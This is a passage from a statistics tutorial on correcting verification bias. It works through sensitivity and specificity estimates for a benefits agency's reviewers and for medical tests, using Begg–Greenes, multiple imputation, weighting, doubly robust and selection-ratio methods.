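After correction, the reviewers' sensitivity is 640 out of 1,100, or 58%, and their specificity is 8,740 out of 8,900, or 98%. They seldom overturn a correct flag, but they let about four in ten wrong ones through. The uncorrected figures, 96% and 75%, could have led a manager to worry instead that reviewers were too eager to overturn flags.

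The 95% interval for the sensitivity is 49% to 68%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 25 missed errors. In the variance formula, the term for upheld flags is 0.038, while the other two terms total less than 0.002.

The agency could therefore get a more precise estimate from the same number of rechecks by moving most of them from overturned flags to upheld flags, where experts learn more about missed errors. Suppose the experts rechecked a random 100 of the overturned flags instead of all 800, and moved the other 700 rechecks to upheld flags. If the error shares stayed the same, they would find about 60 missed errors instead of 25, and the margin of error would shrink from 9.5 percentage points to 6.7.

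### Correcting within groups of similar cases

When a recorded feature of the case also influences which flags get rechecked, the agency can group the flags by that feature and apply the correction within each group.

Suppose 1,200 of the 9,200 upheld flags concern large debts and 8,000 concern small ones. Auditors care more about large debts, so they recheck a random 300 of the large-debt flags and a random 200 of the small-debt flags. They find that 45 of the 300 (15%) and 7 of the 200 (3.5%) are wrong.

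If the agency ignored the size of the debt, it would count 52 wrong flags in 500, or 10.4%. It would then estimate 957 missed errors and a sensitivity of 40%. If it calculated each group separately, it would estimate 180 missed errors among the large debts and 280 among the small ones, for a total of 460, which restores the sensitivity of 58%.

Correcting each group's figures separately can also reveal differences that don't appear in the uncorrected figures. Roger, Pellikka, Bell and colleagues (1997), in *Sex and test verification bias*, studied exercise echocardiography, a version of the same heart test. Its uncorrected sensitivity was almost identical in men (78%) and women (79%), but after correction it was 42% in men and 32% in women. Two teams of caseworkers could likewise have the same uncorrected catch rate but substantially different corrected rates.

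With many recorded features, the groups soon become too small to be useful. Sorting flags by 20 reviewers, five types of case and four bands of debt would make 400 groups, most of them with one recheck or none. The usual solution is a logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several features at once. The agency would fit it to the rechecked flags and use it to estimate, for every flag i, the chance pᵢ that the flag was wrong. Then

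sensitivity = Σ Tᵢpᵢ / Σ pᵢ

specificity = Σ (1 − Tᵢ)(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

where Σ means a sum over all flags. The top of the first fraction adds up the chances for overturned flags only, and the bottom adds them up for every flag. If the model contains nothing but the reviewer's decision, the result is the same as from the simple formulas.

Adding features to the correction doesn't always change the estimate much. Arifin and Yusof analyze data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, of whom 471 also had angiography. The correction lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 82%. Also adjusting for whether the patient was 60 or older raised the estimate to 84%, a small change compared with the interval of 68% to 93% around the 82% estimate. Age was easy to include because the hospital had recorded it for every patient.

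### What an oversight office would have to log

To correct its figures this way, an agency needs the same information about every flag, including the thousands that nobody rechecks. If auditors note the type of case only when they recheck it, the agency can't tell how many unchecked flags are of each type, so it can't apply each type's error share to them.

The most important entry is the reason for each recheck. de Groot and colleagues say that extending the method beyond a single test result requires exact knowledge of the reasons and patterns behind the checks. The agency should distinguish random draws from rechecks prompted by a complaint, a large debt or a supervisor's hunch. It should record the reason before anyone reopens the file, since a reason written afterwards may be influenced by what the auditor found. Hunches are the hardest reason to use, because the agency has no list of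 the files that did not prompt one.

The log also needs to record who reviewed each file. Supervisors may reopen more files from caseworkers they distrust, and if the distrust is justified, those files contain more missed errors than average. An agency that left out the reviewer would then overestimate the errors in everyone else's files. The type of case matters for the same reason. Claims from self-employed people, for example, might be both harder to match with tax records and more likely to be audited.

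The fourth entry is the algorithm's score, if it produces one. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which an auditor reviews some of an AI system's decisions and can't learn whether a decision was wrong without auditing it. Each decision comes with a confidence score, such as the AI model's own stated confidence or a rating from a separate AI verifier. If an office uses such a score to decide which upheld flags to recheck, it has to keep the score it used. If an updated model overwrites the old scores, the office loses the information that made its data missing at random.

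The agency could use the same records for multiple imputation and weighting, the main alternatives to this correction. The records also allow a partial check on the rechecks. De Groot and colleagues advise investigators to report how many cases went unverified and to compare the verified and unverified cases on everything in the record. A large difference in debts, reviewers or scores would be a reason for the agency not to rely on the simple formulas. Close agreement would be only mildly reassuring, because the groups could still differ in something nobody recorded.

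### When the rechecks find few missed errors

Even with perfect records, the correction is unreliable if rechecks reveal only a few missed cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 57%. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% with two cancers among the 40 biopsied, 87% with one, and 100% with none.

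Dannecker and colleagues tested 435 women for the virus that causes cervical cancer, using swabs the women took themselves, and 122 of them had a follow-up examination. The examination found no disease in the women with negative swabs, so the corrected sensitivity was 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding the disease in one of these women would have lowered it to 70%.

They raise a similar objection to the adjusted PSA figures of Punglia and colleagues. The adjusted area under the curve for men under 60 was 0.86, but the published results imply that the study found no cancer among the estimated 2,300 men of that age with a PSA below 0.9 ng/ml. Finding a single cancer among them would have lowered the area to about 0.78, and data from a trial that biopsied men regardless of PSA suggest that well over 100 of them had cancer.

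The correction is more stable when the rechecks find more missed cases. In a heart study where they found 32, the corrected sensitivity was 65%. Cronin and Vickers estimate that it would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40.

Confidence intervals don't fully solve the problem, because the usual ones are too narrow when there are few missed cases. When there are none, the variance formula divides by zero. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data, doesn't help either, because samples drawn from data without a missed case can't contain one. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth got the reference standard. The 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true area under the curve only 77% of the time. When the simulation rechecked 60% of people but almost none of those with the lowest test results,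 coverage fell to 67%, so rechecking many people doesn't make the intervals reliable if too few of them had low results.

This could easily happen in a small office. Suppose the benefits agency rechecked all 800 overturned flags but only 20 of the 9,200 upheld ones. If 5% of upheld flags were wrong, there would be a 36% chance that the 20 contained no missed errors, in which case the agency would report a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The estimate would be 58% if the experts found one missed error and 41% if they found two.

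## Multiple imputation and weighting

The Begg–Greenes correction replaces the missing recheck results with a single estimate. At the benefits agency, the estimate is that 435 of the 8,700 upheld flags nobody reopened are wrong. Multiple imputation fills in the missing results many times, with different plausible values each time. Weighting leaves them blank and counts each rechecked case as several similar ones. In their standard forms, both methods assume, as Begg–Greenes does, that the data are missing at random.

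### Filling in the truth many times

Harel and Zhou (2005), in *Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias*, proposed multiple imputation as an improvement on Begg–Greenes. The technique itself is older, and Donald Rubin developed it for surveys in which some people don't answer. At the benefits agency it would work like this:

1. Fit a model of the truth to the rechecked flags, such as a logistic regression that gives each flag's chance of being wrong.
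2. Shift the model's estimates at random, by about as much as luck could have shifted them. If the experts had drawn a different 500 upheld flags, they might have found 20 or 30 wrong ones instead of 25.
3. Use the shifted model to calculate a chance for every unchecked flag, and label the flag wrong or correct by a random draw with that chance.
4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from the completed data, as if the experts had rechecked all 10,000 flags.
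5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and pool the results.

In one round, step 2 might put the share of wrong flags among the upheld ones at 4.2%, and step 3 might then label 371 of the 8,700 as wrong. Adding the 665 wrong flags the experts found gives 1,036, so the sensitivity in this round is 640/1,036, or 62%. In another round, the share might be 6.1% and the number labeled wrong might be 540, which gives a sensitivity of 53%. The results scatter around 58%, the Begg–Greenes figure.

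The formulas for pooling are known as Rubin's rules. Let M be the number of rounds and Qₘ the sensitivity in round m. Let Uₘ be the variance that Qₘ would have if the completed data were real, which is Qₘ(1 − Qₘ) divided by the number of wrong flags in that round. Then

pooled estimate: Q̄ = (1/M) Σ Qₘ

within-imputation variance: W = (1/M) Σ Uₘ

between-imputation variance: B = [1/(M − 1)] Σ (Qₘ − Q̄)²

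total variance = W + (1 + 1/M)B

W is the uncertainty that would remain if experts had rechecked everything, and B is the extra uncertainty from not knowing the missing truths. The factor 1 + 1/M allows for the limited number of rounds. The 95% interval is the pooled estimate plus or minus about twice the square root of the total variance. In their tutorial, Arifin and Yusof follow a rule of thumb that sets M to roughly the percentage of cases with a missing truth, which would mean 87 rounds for the agency.

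For the agency, W is about 0.0002 and B about 0.002, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the missing rechecks. The margin of error is a little under ten percentage points, about the same as with the Begg–Greenes variance formula.

An analyst who imputed the missing truths only once and treated the result as real data would have the within-imputation variance W but not the between-imputation variance B. The margin would shrink to about three points, and the agency would report a sensitivity of 55% to 61% when the evidence supports a range of 49% to 68%. The completed table has 1,100 wrong flags, but experts saw only 665 of them, and only 25 of those were errors the reviewers had missed.

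Leaving out step 2 is almost as harmful. If the analyst fixed the share at 5% and repeated only the random labelling, the margin would be less than four points. It would reflect how the labels vary from round to round but omit the uncertainty in the 5% estimate, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

Imputation can also give a usable answer when the rechecks find no missed errors. Harel and Zhou start from a prior distribution that in effect adds half a case to each cell of the table. Suppose the experts in the previous section's small audit, who recheck only 20 upheld flags, find no errors. With the extra half case, the share of wrong flags among upheld ones could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 12%, so the sensitivity could be anything from under 40% to almost 100%. This range fairly reflects what can be learned from 20 rechecks, although the centre of such a wide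 range depends heavily on the prior.

### The dispute with Harel and Zhou

Harel and Zhou made a stronger claim for imputation. They simulated small studies with a true sensitivity of 90% and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained that value. With 50 patients, the Begg–Greenes interval contained it only 56% of the time, compared with 94% for their preferred version of imputation. With 200 patients, the figures were 82% and 95%.

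Harel and Zhou's most striking result came from real data on diaphanography, a breast cancer test in which doctors shine light through the breast. Of 900 patients, 67 tested positive, and biopsies of 37 of these found 26 cancers. The other 833 tested negative, and biopsies of 51 found 7 cancers. The estimated sensitivity was 28% with Begg–Greenes and about 71% with the versions of imputation. They concluded that Begg–Greenes was badly wrong.

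A rough calculation casts doubt on the 71%. If the biopsied positives were typical, there were about 47 cancers among all 67 positives, so a sensitivity of 71% would mean only about 19 among the 833 negatives. Biopsies of 51 of those negatives had already found 7 cancers, and at that rate all 833 would include about 114. The 71% can be right only if doctors were very good at choosing which negatives to biopsy, and both methods assume that they had no such skill.

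*Statistics in Medicine* published Harel and Zhou's article in 2006. Alonzo reports that Hanley and colleagues disputed its conclusion in 2007 and that Harel and Zhou replied the same year. Hanley's co-authors were Dendukuri and Begg, and Begg had helped devise the method that Harel and Zhou criticized. De Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008) showed in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited* that the two methods give similar results, and traced the claimed difference to a computational error.

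Harel and Zhou (2008) explained in *Correction* that a typing mistake had made their program add up columns instead of rows, so the figures they had reported as sensitivity and specificity were the positive and negative predictive values. The 71% was therefore close to 26/37, the share of biopsied positives who had cancer. After they fixed the mistake, imputation gave a sensitivity of 29% to 30%, and Begg–Greenes gave 29%.

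The correction mentions only the breast-cancer data, but a liver-scan example in the 2005 version seems to have the same fault. Its imputed sensitivity of 87% almost matches the scan's positive predictive value of 88%. Arifin and Yusof (2025) analysed the same patients in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* and got a sensitivity of 83% by imputation and 84% by Begg–Greenes.

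Harel and Zhou maintained that their conclusions still held, because they rested on the simulations. The simulations are only partly convincing. With 200 patients, the simulated Begg–Greenes interval for specificity has an average width of 32 percentage points. The variance formula gives about 16, which is also the width they report for imputation, so the simulation program may have contained another mistake. The Begg–Greenes intervals for sensitivity have roughly the right width, and they plausibly do often miss the true value, because a symmetric interval fits badly around an estimate near 100%, especially one that depends on two or three missed cases. In small studies, then, imputation may well give better intervals, but there is no good evidence that its estimates are more accurate.

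De Groot's group later compared the methods in *Correcting for partial verification bias* (2011). They took data on 1,292 patients from a published study of deep vein thrombosis, deleted some of the reference results according to various rules, and tried to recover the original accuracy. Both methods worked when the rule was known. The group recommended imputation when the rule is complex or unknown, mainly because it is easier to use with many recorded features. But if doctors chose patients for the reference test for reasons that nobody recorded, the standard form of imputation will be biased too.

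Imputation can do slightly worse than the simple formulas. Arifin and Yusof (2025) simulated samples of 200 patients, a tenth of them diseased, and a test with a true sensitivity of 90%. The average estimate was 78% with imputation and 83% with Begg–Greenes. Both are too low partly because the simulation discarded every dataset with an empty cell, which excluded the samples in which the test missed nobody. Arifin and Yusof call imputation's extra bias unexpected. A likely reason is that a sensitivity estimate near 90% can rise by only ten points from one round of imputation to the next but can fall much further, so averaging over the rounds lowers it. With 1,000 patients, the gap between the two methods was only about one point.

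### Weighting the rechecked cases

Imputation requires an analyst to model which flags are wrong, while weighting requires a model of which flags get rechecked. An agency may understand rechecking better, since its own staff decide which flags to recheck.

Write πᵢ for the chance of a recheck for flag i, given the reviewer's decision and the recorded features. If nobody set these chances in advance, the analyst estimates them with a logistic regression of V on T and X, fitted to all the flags. Each rechecked flag then counts as 1/πᵢ flags. Alonzo gives formulas for tests with a range of possible cut-offs. For a yes-or-no decision they become

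sensitivity = Σ (TᵢVᵢDᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (VᵢDᵢ/πᵢ)

specificity = Σ [(1 − Tᵢ)Vᵢ(1 − Dᵢ)/πᵢ] / Σ [Vᵢ(1 − Dᵢ)/πᵢ]

Unchecked flags have V = 0 and drop out of every sum, so nobody has to guess the truth about them.

In the earlier example with large and small debts, auditors rechecked 300 of the large-debt flags, or one in four, so each of the 45 wrong flags they found counts as 4. They rechecked 200 of the small-debt flags, or one in forty, so each of the 7 wrong ones counts as 40. The total is 180 + 280 = 460 missed errors, the same as Begg–Greenes gives when applied within groups.

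The drawback is that a rechecked file gets a very large weight when auditors rarely recheck files of its type. If auditors had reopened only one of 500 flags of some unusual type and found it was wrong, that file would count as 500 missed errors, more than the estimate for the whole agency.

### Combining the two models

The *doubly robust* estimator uses both models, and it is right on average in large samples if either of them is. Let pᵢ be the modelled chance that flag i is wrong. In place of the truth Dᵢ, which is often missing, the analyst uses

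D̃ᵢ = pᵢ + Vᵢ(Dᵢ − pᵢ)/πᵢ

and calculates

sensitivity = Σ TᵢD̃ᵢ / Σ D̃ᵢ

specificity = Σ (1 − Tᵢ)(1 − D̃ᵢ) / Σ (1 − D̃ᵢ)

The analyst starts with a model's prediction of the truth for every flag. For rechecked flags, the difference between the truth and the prediction is known, and weighting these differences gives an estimate of the model's total error over all flags. The differences average out to zero if the model is right, whatever the weights, and the weighted differences cancel the model's error if the weights are right.

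Suppose the agency's model of the truth leaves out the size of the debt. Every upheld flag then gets the same 10.4% chance of being wrong, and the estimate is again 957 missed errors. The model predicts 31.2 wrong flags among the 300 large-debt rechecks, which is 13.8 too few, and 20.8 among the 200 small-debt rechecks, which is 13.8 too many. The weights are still 4 for large debts and 40 for small ones, so the adjustment is 4 × 13.8 − 40 × 13.8, or about −497, which lowers the estimate to 460.

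The table gives the estimated number of missed errors, depending on which models include the size of the debt.

| Models that include debt size | Imputation or Begg–Greenes | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 460 | 460 | 460 |
| Only the model of the truth | 460 | 957 | 460 |
| Only the model of the rechecks | 957 | 460 | 460 |
| Neither model | 957 | 957 | 957 |

Alonzo and Pepe recommended the doubly robust estimator for this reason. But it doesn't help when there are few missed cases. Cronin and Vickers tried it on their simulated screening data, in which the true area under the ROC curve was 0.75. They selected people for the reference standard five times by the same rule and got estimates of 0.71, 0.86, 0.55, 0.83 and 0.80.

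### Resampling

Arifin and Yusof (2022) use weighting to generate corrected datasets. The analyst draws cases at random from the rechecked ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to 1/πᵢ. The analyst then calculates sensitivity and specificity with the ordinary formulas and averages them over many such samples. Each sample is only as large as the rechecked group, and the estimates varied more than those from other methods.

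The 2025 paper introduces two new versions of inverse probability weighted resampling. In the first, *scaled inverse probability weighted resampling*, each sample is as large as the full dataset. The agency would draw 10,000 files from its 1,300 rechecked ones, with each upheld file 18.4 times as likely to be drawn as an overturned one. The *balanced* version also evens out the numbers of diseased and healthy cases. This makes sensitivity estimates more precise when disease is rare, but the samples no longer reflect the true proportion of disease, so predictive values calculated directly from them are wrong.

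Arifin and Yusof simulated 200 patients with 10% disease, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. The standard error of the estimated sensitivity was 21 percentage points with the 2022 method, 18 with the full-size samples and 15 with the balanced ones. It was 14 with Begg–Greenes or ordinary weighting, so the new versions approach the precision of the older methods. Their main advantage is that an analyst can apply any standard statistical method to the samples. However, 10,000 rows drawn from 1,300 files contain no more evidence than the files do, so Arifin and Yusof repeat the whole procedure on many bootstrap samples to get a valid interval.

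### The methods compared on heart-scan data

The tutorial by Arifin and Yusof applies several of these methods to the 2,688 heart-scan patients from the previous section. The index test was a thallium scan for coronary artery disease, and a patient counted as diseased if angiography showed an artery more than 50% blocked.

| | Rechecked, diseased | Rechecked, healthy | Not rechecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
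| Scan positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Scan negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

The results, with 95% intervals in brackets, are:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 97.5% (95.3–99.7) | 14.4% (10.2–18.6) |
| Begg–Greenes | 81.9% (68.1–93.1) | 59.2% (55.4–62.4) |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% (66.9–93.7) | 58.7% (54.5–62.9) |

The uncorrected sensitivity has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes both corrected estimates. The corrected intervals are about 25 points wide because the estimates depend heavily on five missed cases. Doctors sent 44 of the 1,265 patients with a negative scan for angiography, which found those cases, so each of the five counts as almost 29 patients when weighted. Weighting gives the same 81.9% sensitivity as Begg–Greenes. If angiography had found four missed cases among the 44, the estimate would have been 85%,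 and with six it would have been 79%.

The choice between Begg–Greenes and imputation matters much less, since their estimates are less than two percentage points apart. Their agreement is not evidence that the data are missing at random, because both methods assume it. When Arifin and Yusof also fitted a model in which the disease itself could affect who had angiography, the estimated sensitivity fell to 71%.

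### A study with one check on 221 negatives

The methods have even less data to work with in the PROSTAGRAM study, a trial of prostate screening in 2018 and 2019. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses data from 403 men who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA test. Doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Of the 182 men with a positive result, 165 had the biopsy and 17 withdrew. The other 221 men were negative on all three tests, and only one had a biopsy, because a computer program had detected a lesion on his MRI scan.

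The biopsies found 16 clinically significant cancers, but none in the only biopsied man with three negative tests. The Begg–Greenes method therefore assigned no cancer to the 220 men who had the same results but no biopsy. If his biopsy had found cancer, the method would have assigned cancer to all 220.

For the MRI scan, the different methods gave these figures:

| | Cancers in 403 men | Sensitivity | Specificity |
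|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 16 found | 87.5% (61.7–98.4) | 50.7% (42.4–58.9) |
| Begg–Greenes | 18 | 87.9% (68.8–100) | 78.9% (74.8–82.9) |
| Imputation | 19 | 82.2% (58.9–88.0) | 78.8% (74.4–82.6) |
| Imputation, penalised model | 16 | 87.5% (64.0–96.5) | 78.6% (74.2–82.4) |

Day and colleagues added the penalised model because 16 cancers are too few for a reliable regression on three tests. The model uses Firth's correction, which reduces the bias of logistic regression in small samples. It imputed no cancers in any unchecked man, which is odd because about one in ten of the biopsied men with a positive test had cancer. At that rate, random draws should usually have assigned cancer to one or two of the 17 men who withdrew.

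The corrected specificities are credible, since most of the unchecked men were probably healthy. The corrected sensitivities are much weaker evidence. Day and colleagues expected correction to change the sensitivities little because the men came from the general population, and they took the similar results as support for the methods. But the similarity depends on almost none of the 220 men having cancer, and one clear biopsy can't establish that. Even if half of such men had cancer, a single biopsy would have a 50% chance of being clear.

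If 5% of the 220 had a significant cancer, the MRI scan would have missed 11 more cancers. It found 14 of the 16 known ones, so its sensitivity would be 14/27, or 52%, which is outside all four intervals. The Begg–Greenes interval is too narrow because of the bootstrapping weakness described earlier. The imputation procedure, as Day and colleagues describe it, leaves out the random shift in step 2.

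### Choosing a method for a review log

A review log may record a dozen or more features of each flag, and the number an analyst can use depends on the method. Day and colleagues cite a common guideline that a logistic regression needs at least ten events for each variable. The benefits agency found 25 missed errors, so a model that predicts which upheld flags are wrong can include two or three features. A model that predicts which upheld flags get rechecked can include about 50, because 500 were rechecked.

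Weighting therefore suits an office whose auditors follow many recorded criteria but find few missed errors. It works badly if some kinds of flag are hardly ever rechecked, because the few that are rechecked get very large weights. Arifin and Yusof describe a compromise by He and McDermott, in which the analyst sorts cases into a few bands by their estimated chance of a recheck and applies the Begg–Greenes method within each band. An agency could use five bands instead of the 400 groups in the earlier example.

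Imputation is more useful when the rechecks have found plenty of missed errors and the agency wants to answer several questions with the same data. It could use one set of completed datasets to calculate sensitivity for each office, claim type and month. The imputation model has to include those three variables, or the imputed values will make the groups look more alike than they are. The doubly robust estimator is a sensible choice when the analyst can build both models but doesn't fully trust either. If auditors chose the files at random and the agency wants only one overall figure, the Begg–Greenes formula is enough.

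### Flags of a kind that nobody rechecks

Suppose that 2,000 of the agency's 9,200 upheld flags concern self-employed people, whose accounts take so long to examine that auditors never reopen those files. The experts draw their 500 rechecks from the other 7,200 flags and find 25 wrong, which implies 360 missed errors in that group. They don't know how many missed errors there are among the self-employed. The reviewers' sensitivity is 64% if there are none, and 46% if 20% of the 2,000 flags are wrong.

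Applying Begg–Greenes within groups would mean dividing zero wrong flags by zero rechecks. In weighting, the chance of a recheck is zero, so no file can represent the 2,000. An analyst who runs the formula anyway leaves these flags out and gets 64%, as if the self-employed had no missed errors. The doubly robust estimator has no rechecks to correct the model's predictions for this group, so its estimate is only as good as those predictions.

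Imputation does produce an estimate, but it relies on data from other cases. Suppose experts found that 90% of overturned flags were wrong among the self-employed and 77.5% among everyone else. The odds of a wrong flag are then about 2.6 times as high for the self-employed. A simple logistic regression assumes the same odds ratio for upheld flags, so from the 5% error rate among everyone else it estimates a rate of 12% for the self-employed. That adds 242 missed errors and gives a sensitivity of 52%. Day and colleagues' model similarly used data from men with one or two positive tests to predict cancer in men with none.

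The assumption could be true, but the agency can't test it with the data it has, and more rounds of imputation won't help. Rechecking a random 100 of the 2,000 files would test it. The experts would expect to find about 12 wrong flags if the model is right, and about 5 if upheld flags for the self-employed are no different from the rest.

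## When wrong decisions are more likely to be checked

The methods in the last two sections mostly assume that the data are missing at random. Appeals usually violate this assumption. A claimant who gets a debt notice often knows things about her income that aren't in the agency's file. An appeal could clear the debt if she was paid the right amount, but it would take time and probably fail if the agency overpaid her. Two claimants with identical files can therefore have different reasons to appeal, depending on whether the flag was wrong.

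The same problem arises when a supervisor reopens files on an unrecorded hunch. If wrong flags are more likely to be rechecked for unrecorded reasons like this, the Begg–Greenes correction overestimates the number of missed errors, as it probably did in the smaller stress echocardiography study.

Wrongly flagged people aren't always much more likely to appeal. Some don't appeal because they don't understand the notice or can't find their old payslips. Some people who did hide income appeal anyway, perhaps to delay repayment. To correct its figures, the agency has to estimate how much more likely wrongly flagged people are to appeal.

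### The selection ratio

Xiao-Hua Zhou, who later worked with Harel on multiple imputation, extended the Begg–Greenes correction in 1993 to cover this kind of data. As Alonzo explains, the extended method uses the ratio between two chances of a recheck, one for diseased patients and one for healthy patients with the same test result. For upheld flags, the ratio is

k = P(V = 1 | T = 0, D = 1) / P(V = 1 | T = 0, D = 0)

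This *selection ratio*, k, is 1 if wrong and correct flags are equally likely to be rechecked. If 20% of wrongly flagged people appeal and 5% of correctly flagged people do, k is 4.

Suppose that among 1,000 upheld flags 100 are wrong and 900 are correct. With those appeal rates, 20 of the wrongly flagged people appeal and so do 45 of the others. The odds that a flag is wrong are 20 to 45 among the appeals, or 0.44, but only 100 to 900 among all the upheld flags, or 0.11. The appeals have multiplied the odds by four, which is k. In general,

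odds of a wrong flag among rechecked cases = k × odds among all upheld flags

To undo the selection, the agency divides the odds it sees by k. In the usual letters, the odds among rechecked upheld flags are s₀/r₀, so the true odds are s₀/(kr₀), and

estimated missed errors = n₀s₀/(s₀ + kr₀)

This is the Begg–Greenes estimate with r₀ multiplied by k. Overturned flags have their own selection ratio, which multiplies r₁ in the same way. At the benefits agency this ratio is 1, because the experts recheck every overturned flag. If both ratios are 1, the method is the same as Begg–Greenes.

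Zhou's formulas treat the ratios as known, but in practice they rarely are. According to Arifin and Yusof, the investigator therefore enters a range of possible values and reports the lowest and highest resulting sensitivity.

### The benefits agency with appeals instead of a random sample

Suppose the agency has no random sample of upheld flags, only appeals from 500 people whose flags the reviewers upheld. The experts who decide the appeals find that 150 of these flags were wrong.

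| | Rechecked, wrong flag | Rechecked, correct flag | Not rechecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned | 640 | 160 | 0 | 800 |
| Upheld | 150 | 350 | 8,700 | 9,200 |

The uncorrected sensitivity is 640 out of 790, or 81%. The Begg–Greenes method would apply the 30% error rate found in the appeals to all 9,200 upheld flags, giving an estimate of 2,760 missed errors and a sensitivity of 19%. Its 95% interval, from 16% to 21%, would be much narrower than the interval from the random sample because the appeals revealed six times as many missed errors. But the interval accounts only for chance, and the main source of error here is who chose to appeal.

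The estimate changes a great deal with k:

| Selection ratio k | Missed errors | Sensitivity | Wrongly flagged people who appealed | Correctly flagged people who appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,760 | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1,624 | 28% | 9% | 5% |
| 4 | 890 | 42% | 17% | 4% |
| 8 | 468 | 58% | 32% | 4% |
| 16 | 240 | 73% | 63% | 4% |

Specificity is about 98% in every row. The row for k = 8 almost matches the 460 missed errors that the agency estimated from its random sample, so an agency with both appeals and a random sample could work out its own k. An agency with only appeals has to judge which row is most plausible.

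The fourth column may be the easiest to judge. Staff at an advice centre may have a fair idea whether one in twenty wrongly flagged people appeals or one in three, while few officials will have an opinion about a selection ratio. The agency can also rely less on k by grouping flags by recorded features, as in the earlier correction. If people with large debts appeal more often and their flags are also wrong more often, debt size accounts for part of the overall ratio, so k should be closer to 1 among people with similar debts.

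A *tipping-point analysis* starts from the conclusion instead. Suppose a manager wants to claim that reviewers catch at least half of all wrong flags. Since reviewers overturned 640 wrong flags, the claim is true only if they missed no more than 640. This requires k to be at least 5.7, meaning that at least 23% of wrongly flagged people appealed, compared with 4% of the others. The manager still can't prove that this happened, but someone who knows the claimants can now argue about whether it is plausible.

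Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose reviewers make the same decisions as before, but a new legal aid clinic helps more of the people they wronged to appeal. The number of successful appeals doubles from 150 to 300, while the number of unsuccessful ones stays at 350. The share of appeals that succeed rises from 30% to 46%, and the uncorrected sensitivity falls from 81% to 68%. A newspaper might wrongly report that the agency's decisions had become worse.

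### Every answer that fits the data

An agency can still calculate limits on the sensitivity without guessing k. If the 150 missed errors that the appeals revealed are the only ones, the sensitivity is 81%. If all 8,700 unchecked flags are also wrong, there are 8,850 missed errors and the sensitivity is 7%. The data can't narrow this range without further assumptions.

Kosinski and Barnhart, two biostatisticians, proposed in 2003 that investigators plot all the possibilities. The investigator takes every possible number of diseased patients among the unchecked positives, combines it with every possible number among the unchecked negatives, and calculates the sensitivity and specificity each time. The resulting set of points is the *test ignorance region*. If the two numbers are u₁D and u₀D, Alonzo gives the coordinates as

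sensitivity = (s₁ + u₁D) / (s₁ + u₁D + s₀ + u₀D)

specificity = (r₀ + u₀ − u₀D) / (r₀ + u₀ − u₀D + r₁ + u₁ − u₁D)

At the benefits agency, every overturned flag gets a recheck, so u₁D is zero and the region shrinks to a curve. Each point on the curve corresponds to one value of k. The curve runs from a sensitivity of 7% and a specificity of 69%, where k is about 0.02, to a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 98%, where k is about 26 and every wrongly flagged person has appealed.

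The plot also shows that the agency's uncorrected sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 69% can't both be correct. Each is possible on its own, but they come from opposite ends of the curve. If there are no missed errors beyond the 150, the reviewers were right to uphold the other 9,050 flags, and specificity can't be as low as 69%.

Alonzo's plot for the stress echocardiography study has the same feature. The uncorrected pair, a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 65%, lies outside the region, while the Begg–Greenes pair, 24% and 94%, lies inside it. For specificity to be as low as 65%, at least 323 of the 379 unchecked patients with a negative test would need to have heart disease. The test would then have missed so many cases that its sensitivity could not exceed 16%. An investigator can therefore reject the uncorrected pair without knowing how doctors chose patients for angiography.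 But a point inside the region is only possible, and the region for this study includes sensitivities from 10% to 83%, so being in it gives the Begg–Greenes estimate little support.

If the agency assumes only that wrongly flagged people are at least as likely to appeal as correctly flagged ones, k is at least 1 and the range narrows. The lower limit for sensitivity rises from 7% to 19%, which is the Begg–Greenes figure, and the upper limit stays at 81%.

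### Estimating the selection with a model

In a separate paper, Kosinski and Barnhart proposed a method that gives a single answer without requiring a value for k. It calculates the chance of each combination of truth, decision and recheck by multiplying three parts together.

For the agency, the first part is P(D | X), the chance that a flag is wrong given its recorded features X. The second is P(T | D, X), the chance that the reviewer overturns the flag, which gives sensitivity and specificity directly. The third is P(V | T, D, X), the chance of a recheck. Each part has its own logistic regression. The third regression includes D, so who appeals can depend on whether the flag is wrong.

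The obstacle is that D is unknown for the unchecked flags. The method deals with this by means of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Arifin and Yusof set out in steps:

1. Enter each rechecked flag once. Enter each unchecked flag twice, once as wrong and once as correct, with two weights that add up to one.
2. Fit the three regressions to the weighted data.
3. Use the fitted regressions to recalculate the weights. An unchecked flag's new weight as "wrong" is the chance that it is wrong, given the reviewer's decision, its features and the fact that nobody rechecked it.
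4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates hardly change.

This model gave a sensitivity of 71% for the thallium heart scans in the previous section (95% interval 62% to 80%), compared with 82% from Begg–Greenes. The data can't support the 71% estimate, although the model has the advantage of not assuming that the data are missing at random.

The thallium table has six counts, but only five can vary freely once the total is fixed. The published figures match a model with six parameters: one for how common the disease is, two for sensitivity and specificity, and three for the chance of angiography (a baseline, an effect of the scan result and an effect of the disease). Because the model has more parameters than free counts, many sets of values fit the table perfectly, with sensitivity anywhere between 49% and 97.5%. Statisticians say that such a model is *not identified*. The algorithm still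 returns an answer, but that answer depends on its starting point and stopping rule.

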